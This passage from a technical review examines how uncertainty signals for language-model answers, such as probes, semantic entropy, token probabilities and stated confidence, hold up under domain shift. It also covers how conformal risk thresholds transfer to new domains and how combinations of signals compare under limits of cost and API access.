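Probes trained on raw activations from benchmarks did little better than chance on unfamiliar domains. Internal variance transferred well enough to match semantic entropy, and it doesn't require drawing samples. But average token entropy, one of the three numbers in internal variance, did about as well with no training, so the labels and the other two numbers added very little on average. In individual models, a benchmark-trained probe was sometimes slightly better than the untrained signals and sometimes slightly worse.

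The results also varied widely by subject. For Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 on landmarks and 0.62 on events. Only the first set of biographies had labels based on reference texts. For the other eight sets, the judge relied on its own knowledge. Many of those sets also contained few errors. Gemma got 95% of its claims about books right, which left only about 30 errors to detect.

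### Cases in which probes transferred better

Kossen and colleagues argued in 2024 that a probe would transfer better if it learned to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, because semantic entropy is a property of the model while correctness also depends on facts outside it. They used four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions) and models of up to 70 billion parameters, and tested probes on a set left out of training. Their semantic entropy probes did better than correctness probes on unfamiliar questions, but worse than the sampling-based methods.

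The result supports the choice of target, and it matters to developers with many questions but no reference answers. It doesn't show that probes outrank untrained signals after a domain shift. The sampling-based methods included semantic entropy itself and a version of P(True) whose prompt contained sampled answers and worked examples.

Code provides better evidence for probes. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge them with a single "Yes" or "No". Both models are larger than most of those in other studies of confidence. One test was how well each confidence signal predicted whether the model's verdict was right. A system could use these predictions to decide when to withhold the verdict or run proper tests. The untrained baseline was the probability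 the model gave to its own verdict.

Campos and colleagues tried to find the part of the activations that determines the verdict. They ran the model on two programs, a base and a source, and replaced part of the base's activation vector with the matching part of the source's:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The columns of R define a subspace, a small set of directions in the activations. R was trained so that the model would give the source's verdict after the swap. A probe read only the activations in this subspace. The idea is that directions the model uses to reach its verdict should transfer to new domains better than directions that merely correlate with correct verdicts.

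They trained this probe on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on programs in another of the three. For Qwen3-Coder, its AUROC was 0.09 higher than the baseline's on the new language, compared with 0.11 higher in-distribution. It also beat the best method that did not use such a subspace by 0.04 on average. For gpt-oss-20b, no method stood out. When the change was between a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles and one of practical programming tasks, no method reliably predicted whether verdicts were correct.

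The signals transferred between benchmarks more successfully on the other task, which was to predict whether the program itself was correct. This was largely because they tracked problem difficulty, and they were much weaker at separating good from bad solutions to the same problem. That is a serious weakness when choosing among several candidate programs, but it matters less for abstention, because a system still reduces its risk by declining the problems its model usually fails.

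### Why the findings conflict

The size of the shift explains much of the disagreement. Srey and colleagues' probes kept most of their AUROC when they moved between sets of short questions, but lost much more when the type of question changed. A developer can therefore expect a smaller loss when moving a probe from one set of short factual questions to another than when moving it from trivia to multiple choice. However, a shared format does not guarantee transfer. Campos and colleagues' two benchmarks differed in language but used the same kind of programming problem and the same "Yes" or "No" verdict, and the signals still failed to transfer.

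Papers also differ in their test sets and baselines. Stacey and colleagues reviewed 13 papers that tested probes under some kind of distribution shift and found that no two used the same combination of unfamiliar test sets. Six of the 13 lacked a strong untrained baseline based on token probabilities, and eight lacked a strong trained one, such as a plain probe on a middle layer. Seven reported that their method beat every baseline on unfamiliar data, but according to the published overview, none of those seven included both kinds of strong baseline. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), a well-known paper on the optimistic side, had neither.

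The strength of the untrained baseline, MSP, also depends on the model. ProbeDrift's main comparison used base models that answered short questions directly, which suits MSP. Reasoning before the answer can push token probabilities close to 1 and make MSP nearly useless. A probe trained on another domain might then outperform MSP only because MSP is so weak. ProbeDrift doesn't test this, so its ranking of MSP over probes may not hold for the reasoning models that many products now use.

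The PubMedQA results show that changing the labels can reverse the conclusion even when the model, the probe and the questions stay the same. A probe's advantage is most convincing when it holds under human labels or under labels the probe was not trained on.

These four studies only partly compare the untrained signals. ProbeDrift covers MSP and semantic entropy, and Srey and colleagues cover token scores and semantic entropy. Only two studies use versions of P(True). Kossen and colleagues use a sampling-based version, and Campos and colleagues use the probability of "Yes" to predict whether a program is correct. None of the four studies tested stated confidence, so they can't show whether it would rank above or below a borrowed probe.

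### Questions beyond the model's knowledge

A question may also be unfamiliar because the model can't know the answer. Some facts are too obscure, and some questions have no answer because they contain a false assumption or an invented name. The ideal signal would give every answer to such questions a low score.

Suppose a user asks what year the novelist Edla Varn, who doesn't exist, published her first book. If the model spreads its probability roughly evenly over 20 years, each year gets about 0.05. MSP is low, and ten samples will probably give several different years, so semantic entropy is high. Both signals would lead the system to decline.

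Suppose a user asks which language people speak in Vale do Orimar, an invented town in Brazil. The model is likely to answer "Portuguese" every time with high probability. MSP is then high and semantic entropy is zero, because both signals depend on how many answers are plausible. An invented name often allows many plausible answers, but this question has only one. With P(True), the model judges the claim itself and could in principle catch the false assumption that the town exists. But P(True) may also be high, because "Portuguese" is such a plausible answer for a Brazilian town.

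A probe trained on an ordinary benchmark has no invented names in its training data, because every question there has a correct answer. It could still give low scores to answers about invented names if the model represents unfamiliar names in a distinctive way and if rare names in the training set went with wrong answers. This topic shortcut would help with invented names, but it would also lower the scores of correct answers about obscure real people.

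Results for untrained signals are encouraging on rare facts that do have answers. In Gabriel and Wang's experiment, first-token confidence and agreement in meaning both ranked answers better on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, than on TriviaQA, while stated confidence hardly changed. Srey and colleagues found a similar pattern with biographies. The models got only 33% to 58% of the biography claims right, yet semantic entropy and token entropy ranked these claims better than those in the eight other sets, on most of which the models were far more accurate. Better labels for the biographies may explain part of that difference.

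P(True) is particularly weak on unfamiliar domains because, as Davidson and colleagues found, models can't recognize the answers to the most obscure questions. On those questions, P(True) will lead the system to decline only if the model tends towards "False" when it has no information. If the model tends towards "True" instead, the system would accept the answers the model knows least about.

AUROC is undefined on a set of questions with no answer, because it compares correct answers with wrong ones and here every answer is wrong. An evaluator has to mix these questions with answerable ones and report how often the system declines each kind. Otherwise, a signal could look excellent just by giving low scores to every question with an unusual name, including those the model would have answered correctly.

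## Whether a threshold set on one domain holds on another

The same threshold can let through far more mistakes in one domain than in another, even when the signal ranks answers equally well in both. This is because the risk at a threshold, unlike AUROC, also depends on how often the model is right.

### The same threshold at two levels of accuracy

Suppose a threshold passes 80% of a model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. On trivia, the model gets 80 of 100 questions right, so the system returns 64 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, a risk of about 6%. On medical questions, the model gets 30 of 100 right. With the same threshold, the system returns 24 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, a risk of about 37%. AUROC is the same in both domains if the score distribution for correct answers and the score distribution for wrong answers both stay the same.

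If a is the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass, then

$$\frac{\text{risk}}{1-\text{risk}} = \frac{f}{t}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

The fall in accuracy from 80% to 30% makes the last factor about nine times as large. A stricter threshold can compensate by lowering f/t, but the model may then answer far fewer questions. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow normal distributions of equal width, returning the risk on medical questions to 6% would reduce coverage from 38% to about 6%.

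The scores themselves can also drift. A new prompt might raise or lower every score by the same amount, which leaves AUROC unchanged but alters how many answers pass. These are the results for the same normal distributions:

| Change | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 68% | 6% |
| Accuracy falls to 30% | 80% | 20% | 38% | 37% |
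| All scores rise | 95% | 50% | 86% | 12% |
| All scores fall | 50% | 5% | 41% | 2% |

With labelled answers from the new domain, a developer can tell the two causes apart, though real shifts often combine them. Lower accuracy doesn't change either pass rate, while drift changes only the pass rates. Without labels, the developer can only watch coverage, which is a poor guide to risk. Coverage falls to about 40% in both the second and fourth rows, but the risk is 37% in one and 2% in the other.

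### One threshold for familiar and unfamiliar questions

In the early study by Kamath and colleagues, the BERT-based system answered 81% of questions correctly on SQuAD, the dataset it was trained on, and between 18% and 48% on five other datasets. When it gave its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. The lower overall accuracy is enough to explain this drop. If correct and wrong answers had each kept the same distribution of scores, the fall in average accuracy from 81% to 39% would have reduced accuracy at 0.6 from 80% to roughly 37%.

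The system's probabilities worked well when the test questions came from one source, even an unfamiliar one. To do better on mixtures, Kamath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from the five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. They included answers from one unfamiliar set in its training data and tested it on another. On an even mixture of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions, the classifier let the system answer 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using the original probabilities. These figures use the best threshold in hindsight, so they don't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have kept accuracy at 80%.

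### Actual risk against target risk

More recent studies set a threshold for a target risk and then measure the actual risk after a domain shift. Target calibration error is based on the same comparison. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved thresholds from TriviaQA to Natural Questions and between sets of texts in which open models had to identify names. The actual risk exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers.

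Sampling consistency separated correct from wrong answers about equally well on the two question sets, with an average AUROC of 0.816 on TriviaQA and 0.805 on Natural Questions. But the models got 44% of answers wrong on TriviaQA and 80% on Natural Questions. If a threshold accepted 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones on both sets, 16% of the accepted answers would be wrong on TriviaQA and 51% on Natural Questions.

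Even a perfect signal would have to decline most of the Natural Questions. If 80 of 100 answers are wrong, the system can return at most the 20 correct ones and two wrong ones before its risk passes 10%. For an error rate μ and a target α, Kotte gives the smallest possible share of declined questions as

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

which is 78% here. The 16 transfers were therefore a severe test. The models got at least 40% wrong on every new set, and Kotte's method could rarely guarantee a 10% risk on these tasks even without a shift.

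Thresholds can hold up much better when the two domains differ less. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact and applied them to FactScore, another benchmark of long factual text. The actual risk stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the lower ones.

A threshold can also fail when the questions stay the same but the prompt changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) set a threshold on Qwen3-4B's token probabilities for ARC-Challenge, with a target risk of 10%. The risk was 7% with the original prompt and 8% with a more formal wording. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, the risk rose to 20% and coverage fell from 87% to 67%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to more spread-out probabilities. But lower scores alone would normally reduce risk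 as well as coverage, so the model probably became less accurate or its scores became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Changing only the mix of easy and hard questions can make a threshold miss its risk target. When Salem and colleagues raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half, Qwen's average risk rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, and the share of trials above the 10% target rose from 11% to 47%. They had defined difficulty by the same score that decided which questions to answer, but when they defined it by another model's scores, 31% of trials were still above the target.

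These studies mostly transfer thresholds between domains for one signal at a time or report combined results for several signals, so they don't establish which family of signals has the thresholds that transfer best.

### A conversion learned on the wrong questions

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by first converting scores to probabilities of being correct. Zollo and colleagues tested whether their unlabelled conversion, which maps token probability to the rate of agreement between samples, survives a shift. They changed the language of the mathematics problems, moved between two mathematics sets, and moved among three sets of factual questions. These are average calibration errors (ECE) after each shift:

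| Signal | Language | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Converted token probability | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Probe trained on agreement, then converted | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

In the mathematics transfer, the conversion made token probabilities worse, although it had reduced their error to 0.045 with matching data. The conversion never ranks a lower token probability above a higher one, so any damage not caused by new ties came from the scale of the scores. The same token probability corresponded to different rates of agreement on the two sets.

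The conversion still helped in the other two shifts, though its error on factual questions was nearly twice the 0.094 with matching data. Agreement among 100 samples doesn't use a fitted conversion, so a mismatch in the calibration data can't affect it. The results cover calibration but not the risk at a transferred threshold.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold with a statistical guarantee, much like Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure. Kotte's version works as follows:

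1. Score and mark the answers to a set of held-out questions, called calibration questions.
2. Start with a strict threshold and find the error rate among the answers that pass.
3. Add a margin for chance to get an upper limit on the true risk.
4. If the limit is within the target, try a slightly lower threshold. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

For n passing answers with an observed error rate R̂, the simplest limit is

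$$U = \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. If 20 of 500 passing answers are wrong and δ is 0.1, the limit is 4% + 5.5% = 9.5%, which meets a 10% target. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold then keeps the true risk within the target. A poor signal doesn't void the guarantee but makes the system decline more.

The guarantee requires the calibration and test questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. This assumption's role is easiest to see in conformal prediction, a related method that returns a set of possible answers. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to multiple-choice questions.

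Suppose a developer scores each of 99 calibration questions as 1 minus the model's probability for the correct option. If a new question is exchangeable with these, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The system returns every option that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest calibration score. The returned set therefore contains the correct option at least 90% of the time.

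On a harder domain, the new score is more likely to fall near the top of the ranking, so the 90% is no longer guaranteed. The limit U also fails, because it allows for chance in the calibration sample but not for a change in what users ask. Collecting more questions from the old domain only makes the estimate of that domain's risk more precise.

### A few labels from the new domain

The most direct fix is to label some answers from the new domain and use them to choose a new threshold. After the change to a reasoning prompt, doing this cut Qwen's risk from 20% to 7% but also cut coverage from 67% to 36%.

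A standard binomial calculation gives the minimum number of labels a developer needs. Showing with 95% confidence that risk is at most 10% takes 29 answered questions with no mistakes, 46 with one or 61 with two. A 5% target takes 59 with no mistakes, and a 1% target takes 299. These counts include only answers that pass the threshold, so at 40% coverage the developer has to label two and a half times as many.

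Salem and colleagues measured how coverage grows with the number of labels when Llama-3.1-8B moves from MMLU-Pro to the easier ARC-Challenge:

| Data used to set the threshold | 25 new labels | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Old domain, reweighted | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Both domains pooled | 33% | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| New domain only | 0% | 28% | 56% | 70% |

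Here the old threshold was too strict and reduced coverage unnecessarily. With 100 labels, using only the new domain was already better than pooling the two domains. The table doesn't report the actual risk, so it can't show whether every threshold was safe.

More labels don't always solve the problem. In a transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, coverage stayed at zero even with 500 labels. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two datasets. But a threshold set only on TriviaQA involves no transfer, so the model's accuracy or the confidence signal must have been too poor on TriviaQA itself.

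A system that keeps receiving feedback can also adjust its threshold as it runs. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports that its method stayed close to its target when questions moved from general knowledge to medicine, though less efficiently. Kotte's online method missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, as did the fixed thresholds. However, Kotte's update rule, as printed, lowers the threshold after a mistake, which lets more answers through, so this result is weak evidence against online methods.

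### Reweighting the old labels

If the developer has questions from the new domain but no labels, they can weight the old calibration data to resemble the new questions. Suppose 1,000 calibration answers pass a threshold, 800 on trivia with 24 mistakes and 200 on medicine with 30 mistakes. The observed risk is 5.4%. If the answered questions in the new domain are 20% trivia and 80% medicine, each trivia answer gets a weight of 0.25 and each medical answer a weight of 4. The estimated risk becomes (6 + 120)/1,000 = 12.6%, so the threshold is too permissive for a 10% target.

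Usually the developer doesn't know the categories or their shares. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, turn each question into a vector that represents its meaning and train a classifier to distinguish old questions from new ones. The weight for a vector z is

$$w(z) = \frac{P(\text{new}\mid z)}{P(\text{old}\mid z)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{old})}{P(\text{new})}.$$

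This method needs unlabelled questions from the new domain, and it assumes that the model is equally likely to answer similar questions correctly in both domains. If medical questions from patients and from exams have similar vectors but the model does worse on one kind, the weights can't correct for the difference.

Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. By a common rule of thumb ((Σw)²/Σw²), the 1,000 weighted answers in the example give only about as much precision as 308 equally weighted ones. If almost no old question resembles the new ones, standard weighting can return a set containing every possible answer, which is valid but useless. Lin and colleagues avoid this by limiting the influence of the new question's weight. They report more reliable results on MMLU than unweighted conformal prediction gives, but their guarantee covers sets of answers, not the risk among answered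 questions.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, prove that if a developer knows only an upper bound on the weights, then in general no amount of data is enough to guarantee both a maximum risk and a minimum coverage. In 1,024 simulated cases, their method certified a threshold in 583 with the true weights, but in only eight with estimated weights. It made no false guarantees with either. In a test that moved from SQuAD to questions about news articles, it certified no threshold.

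### Flagging unfamiliar questions before scoring

Before using the confidence score, a system can also check whether a question resembles its calibration data, for example by measuring distance in the model's activations, as Hybrid Back-Off does. This requires no labels from the new domain, but the developer has to decide what to do with questions flagged as different.

Declining all questions from outside the training domain avoids wrong answers to them, but it also rejects those the model would have answered correctly. In Kamath and colleagues' even mixture of SQuAD and other questions, a perfect check that accepted only the SQuAD questions would give 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. The model's own probabilities achieved close to the same result, and the trained classifier reached 56% coverage at nearly the same accuracy. A real check would also make mistakes, and it can't detect a change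 in accuracy on questions that look familiar.

The system can instead apply a separate threshold to flagged questions, which again requires suitable calibration data. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested this approach in 27 combinations of shifted questions and random seeds. With a 10% target, the separate threshold exceeded the target in six tests and averaged 60% coverage, while a single threshold set on pooled data exceeded it in three and averaged 56%. The separate threshold never exceeded a 5% target, but the system answered only 1.4% of questions.

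## Combining signals and choosing among them under limits of cost and access

The best signal can change with the model even when the questions stay the same. Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe on four open models and three question sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, which consists of medical multiple-choice questions rewritten without their options. From each set they used 700 questions for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA, with the rank correlation between the two scores:

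| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Correlation | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.51 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.54 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.796 |

With so few test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.05, so part of the variation between models may be due to chance.

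### How a probe separates answers with zero entropy

Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero because all ten samples agreed. The probe read the activations at the last token before the answer and didn't depend on the samples. It gave these answers a wide range of scores and often marked the wrong ones as riskier.

Phillips and colleagues joined the two scores with a logistic regression:

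$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 u_{\text{ent}} + \beta_2 u_{\text{probe}}),$$

where u_ent is the entropy and u_probe is one minus the probe's probability that the answer is correct. Suppose the fitted values are β₀ = −2, β₁ = 1.5 and β₂ = 3. Two answers have zero entropy, and the probe gives one a 0.9 chance of being correct and the other 0.3. Their combined risks are 0.15 and 0.52, so a system that withholds answers above 0.3 returns only the first. A small neural network did no better than the regression at joining the scores.

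Separating the zero-entropy answers matters most at strict risk targets, where the system returns only the answers with the lowest entropy. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe let the system reach lower error rates and brought its actual risk closer to the target. Adding the probe to the average token log-probability reduced the average target calibration error from 0.187 to 0.070. Adding it to semantic entropy reduced the error only from 0.071 to 0.061, which is within the uncertainty of the estimates. With semantic entropy, the probe also lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved E-AURC from 0.132 to 0.114. It seems to have improved the ranking of the most confident answers and worsened the ranking of less confident ones.

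### Where the combination failed

In Phillips and colleagues' detailed results, adding the probe to semantic entropy had mixed effects. Over the 12 combinations of model and question set, it improved AUROC in five, E-AURC in seven and target calibration error in five. Average AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA, but fell from 0.76 to 0.74 on BioASQ and from 0.70 to 0.69 on MedicalQA. Phillips and colleagues nevertheless describe the gains from adding the probe as consistent, with semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the main exception.

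MedicalQA was the hardest set, with 17% to 23% of answers correct. On this set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772 for Ministral, the probe 0.569 and the combination 0.628. A good combination would have given the probe almost no weight. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe is harder to calibrate when the model is rarely right.

The way Phillips and colleagues fitted the weights may also have contributed. They trained the probe and the regression on the same 700 answers, so the regression was fitted to probe scores that looked more reliable than they were. They acknowledge this as a mild optimistic bias, but on separate test questions it would tend to hurt the combination by giving the probe too much weight. A developer can avoid this with cross-validation, by fitting the probe on four fifths of the training answers, scoring the remaining fifth, repeating this for each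 fifth, and fitting the regression to those scores.

The probe was more useful alongside signals that need no sampling. Combining it with a semantic entropy probe gave an average AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA, almost as high as semantic entropy from ten samples. The combination scored lower than sampled semantic entropy on BioASQ (0.73 against 0.76) and MedicalQA (0.66 against 0.70). Phillips and colleagues caution that these results may not carry over to long texts or multi-step reasoning.

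### When two signals are better than one

A combination helps if the two signals make different mistakes. Suppose each signal's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. If the means differ by d₁ for one signal and d₂ for the other, and ρ is the correlation between the signals among answers that are all correct or all wrong, the best weighted sum has

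$$d = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho d_1 d_2}{1-\rho^2}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Combining two signals that each have an AUROC of 0.80 gives an AUROC of 0.88 if ρ is 0, 0.83 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.81 if ρ is 0.9. The correlations in the TriviaQA table are probably higher than ρ because they cover correct and wrong answers together, and two useful signals will correlate to some extent just because both give correct answers better scores.

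The weights must also suit the data. If the second signal has an AUROC of only 0.60 and ρ is 0, the best weights raise the first signal's 0.80 to 0.81, while equal weights lower it to 0.78. A change of domain can lower AUROC further. Suppose two uncorrelated signals at 0.80 reach 0.88 with equal weights on familiar questions, and one of them drops to chance on unfamiliar ones. The combination then falls to 0.72, below the 0.80 of the other signal alone. Weights fitted on familiar data can therefore fail on unfamiliar data, as a probe can, which is why Hybrid Back-Off shifts all the weight to MSP for unfamiliar answers.

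### Agreement combined with stated confidence

A combination with fixed weights avoids this fitting step. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, averaged two signals that need only text. One was the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and the other was the mean stated confidence of those samples. They tested three open reasoning models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 mostly multiple-choice tasks. These are average AUROCs:

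| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining the two signals with two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight. Each sample contains a full chain of reasoning, so using two instead of eight saves about three quarters of the computation.

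The mathematics column overstates the gain. One of its three tasks has only 60 competition problems, on which a single stated confidence did unusually badly. Without that task, the gain from moving from one stated confidence to the two-sample combination falls from 0.129 to 0.079, close to the 0.064 in the other two columns. Because the returned answer is the most common one among the samples, the signals rank slightly different answers as the number of samples changes. Del and colleagues report only AUROC, so the risk at a given coverage is unknown.

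The exact weights made little difference as long as both signals had some weight, probably partly because many answers tie on agreement. Two samples either agree, for a score of 1, or disagree, for a score of 0.5, and stated confidence mostly varies over a narrow range near the top. With equal weights, two matching answers with a stated confidence of 80% score 0.90, while two conflicting answers with 95% score 0.725. Agreement therefore sorts the answers into two large groups, and stated confidence orders them within each group. Del and colleagues found that the two signals correlated least with few samples and in mathematics, where combining them also helped most.

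### Token probabilities combined with stated digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues compute their probability-weighted version of stated confidence as

$$s = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units} = d).$$

Suppose a model writes "95", with probabilities of 0.8 on 9 and 0.2 on 8 for the tens digit, and 0.7 on 5 and 0.3 on 0 for the units digit. The score is 88 + 3.5 = 91.5. The formula treats the digits as independent, which is an approximation.

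On their four classification sets with Qwen3-32B, this score had an AUARC (higher is better) of 0.736, compared with 0.713 for the written number, and was the highest of any signal they tested. It used 1.7 times as many tokens as giving the label alone. Averaging the stated confidence of four samples did nearly as well but used 6.8 times as many tokens as the label alone. AUROC improved much less, from 0.661 for the written number to 0.670, so most of the benefit probably came from breaking ties.

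### What each signal requires

| Signal | Access | Labels needed to build it | Extra model calls per question | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None | None | Often close to 1 after reasoning |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or text with repeated replies | None | One, with a one-token reply | Accepts the model's own false beliefs |
| Stated confidence | Text | None | None, or one short call | Too few distinct values |
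| Agreement and semantic entropy | Text | None | One to ten full answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Misses errors repeated in every sample |
| Correctness probe | Weights | A few hundred to several thousand marked answers | None | Loses accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question |

Developers using closed models often can't get token probabilities, especially from reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities from GPT-6 models only when reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. A developer can therefore get token probabilities from some of the cheaper models, but only with reasoning turned off.

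Output format can also block access to token probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that these two older models returned none when the reply had to follow a fixed data format, even with reasoning off.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but it ignores requests for token probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, got an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through a similar interface. That evidence is older and doesn't show what Google's own interface provides for current models.

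These limits affect sampling too. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one answer per call, so ten samples take ten calls. It also rejects temperatures below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models, and GPT-6 models don't accept a temperature setting while reasoning is on. A system can still measure agreement between samples, but it can't use the lower temperatures from some studies or generate a greedy answer. It can return the most common sample instead.

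### With access to text only

For a reasoning model, moderate evidence supports drawing two answers, asking for a confidence with each, and averaging agreement and stated confidence. The method improved results in all three groups of tasks and required no fitted weights, but the models tested were open and much smaller than current commercial ones, and most questions were multiple choice. Open-ended questions would also require a way to recognize when two answers mean the same thing.

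Podolak and Verma drew ten short answers without reasoning and found that semantic entropy, which measures agreement among answers, ranked answers much better than stated confidence did. This doesn't show that agreement alone is enough when a model reasons at length. Del and colleagues drew a few answers with long reasoning, and in a direct comparison on gpt-oss-20b they found that agreement was much weaker with extended reasoning than with brief reasoning. For short factual answers given without reasoning, agreement among about ten samples remains a good choice, though LM-Polygraph found it only slightly ahead of stated confidence for GPT-4o-mini.

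If the budget allows only one call, the developer can ask for two guesses with a confidence for each and use the higher one. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned before classifying each text:

| Signal | AUARC | Tokens, relative to the label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.732 | 4.0 |
| One stated confidence | 0.794 | 1.3 |
| Two guesses with confidences | 0.803 | 1.5 |
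| Stated confidence averaged over four samples | 0.807 | 5.2 |

Two guesses gave most of the benefit of four samples while using less than a third of the tokens. The task was classification with a fixed list of labels, so the result is weaker evidence for questions where the model must produce a name or a date.

### With open weights and labelled answers from the target domain

A correctness probe is the natural starting point because it adds almost no computation per question. There is fairly strong evidence that it is competitive with semantic entropy for short factual answers from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues, using 5,000 to 10,000 labels, found the two nearly tied, with the probe ahead after accuracy training. Phillips and colleagues used only 700 labels, and their probe's average AUROC was 0.03 to 0.04 below that of semantic entropy in all three question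 sets.

That gap may overstate the probe's disadvantage, because Phillips and colleagues read the activations before the model answered. Orgad and colleagues got better results from the tokens of the answer, so a developer who can wait for the answer should probe those tokens.

The case for adding semantic entropy to the probe is weaker. Adding it raised the probe's AUROC in all 12 of Phillips and colleagues' combinations, by 0.03 on average, but in seven of them the two signals together still scored below semantic entropy alone. A developer who can generate ten samples per question should compare the probe, semantic entropy and the two together on held-out answers, at the coverage or target risk the system will use. With about 150 test questions, a difference of 0.03 in AUROC could easily be due to chance.

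### With open weights and no labels in a new domain

The evidence is fairly strong against using a probe in one domain that was trained on raw activations from another, particularly if the type of question also changes. The same applies to combination weights fitted elsewhere. The choice among untrained signals depends mainly on how the model answers.

For short answers given without reasoning, MSP is the best-supported choice, based on its results in ProbeDrift. The support is moderate because the main comparison used only two base models and three sets of short-answer questions.

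When a model reasons before answering, MSP is much less reliable, so agreement combined with stated confidence is the better option. Del and colleagues fitted nothing to their 17 tasks, so their results are relevant to a new domain. The evidence for this choice is still weaker than for short direct answers, because ProbeDrift didn't test this combination.

Long answers are the hardest case. Scores for whole answers did little better than chance in ProbeDrift. In Srey and colleagues' tests, average token entropy and semantic entropy ranked single claims with AUROCs of about 0.65. Splitting the text into claims and withholding the doubtful ones therefore looks more promising than withholding the whole answer, but with AUROCs this low, many errors would remain.

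Whichever signal the developer picks, setting a threshold for a target risk still requires some labels from the new domain.
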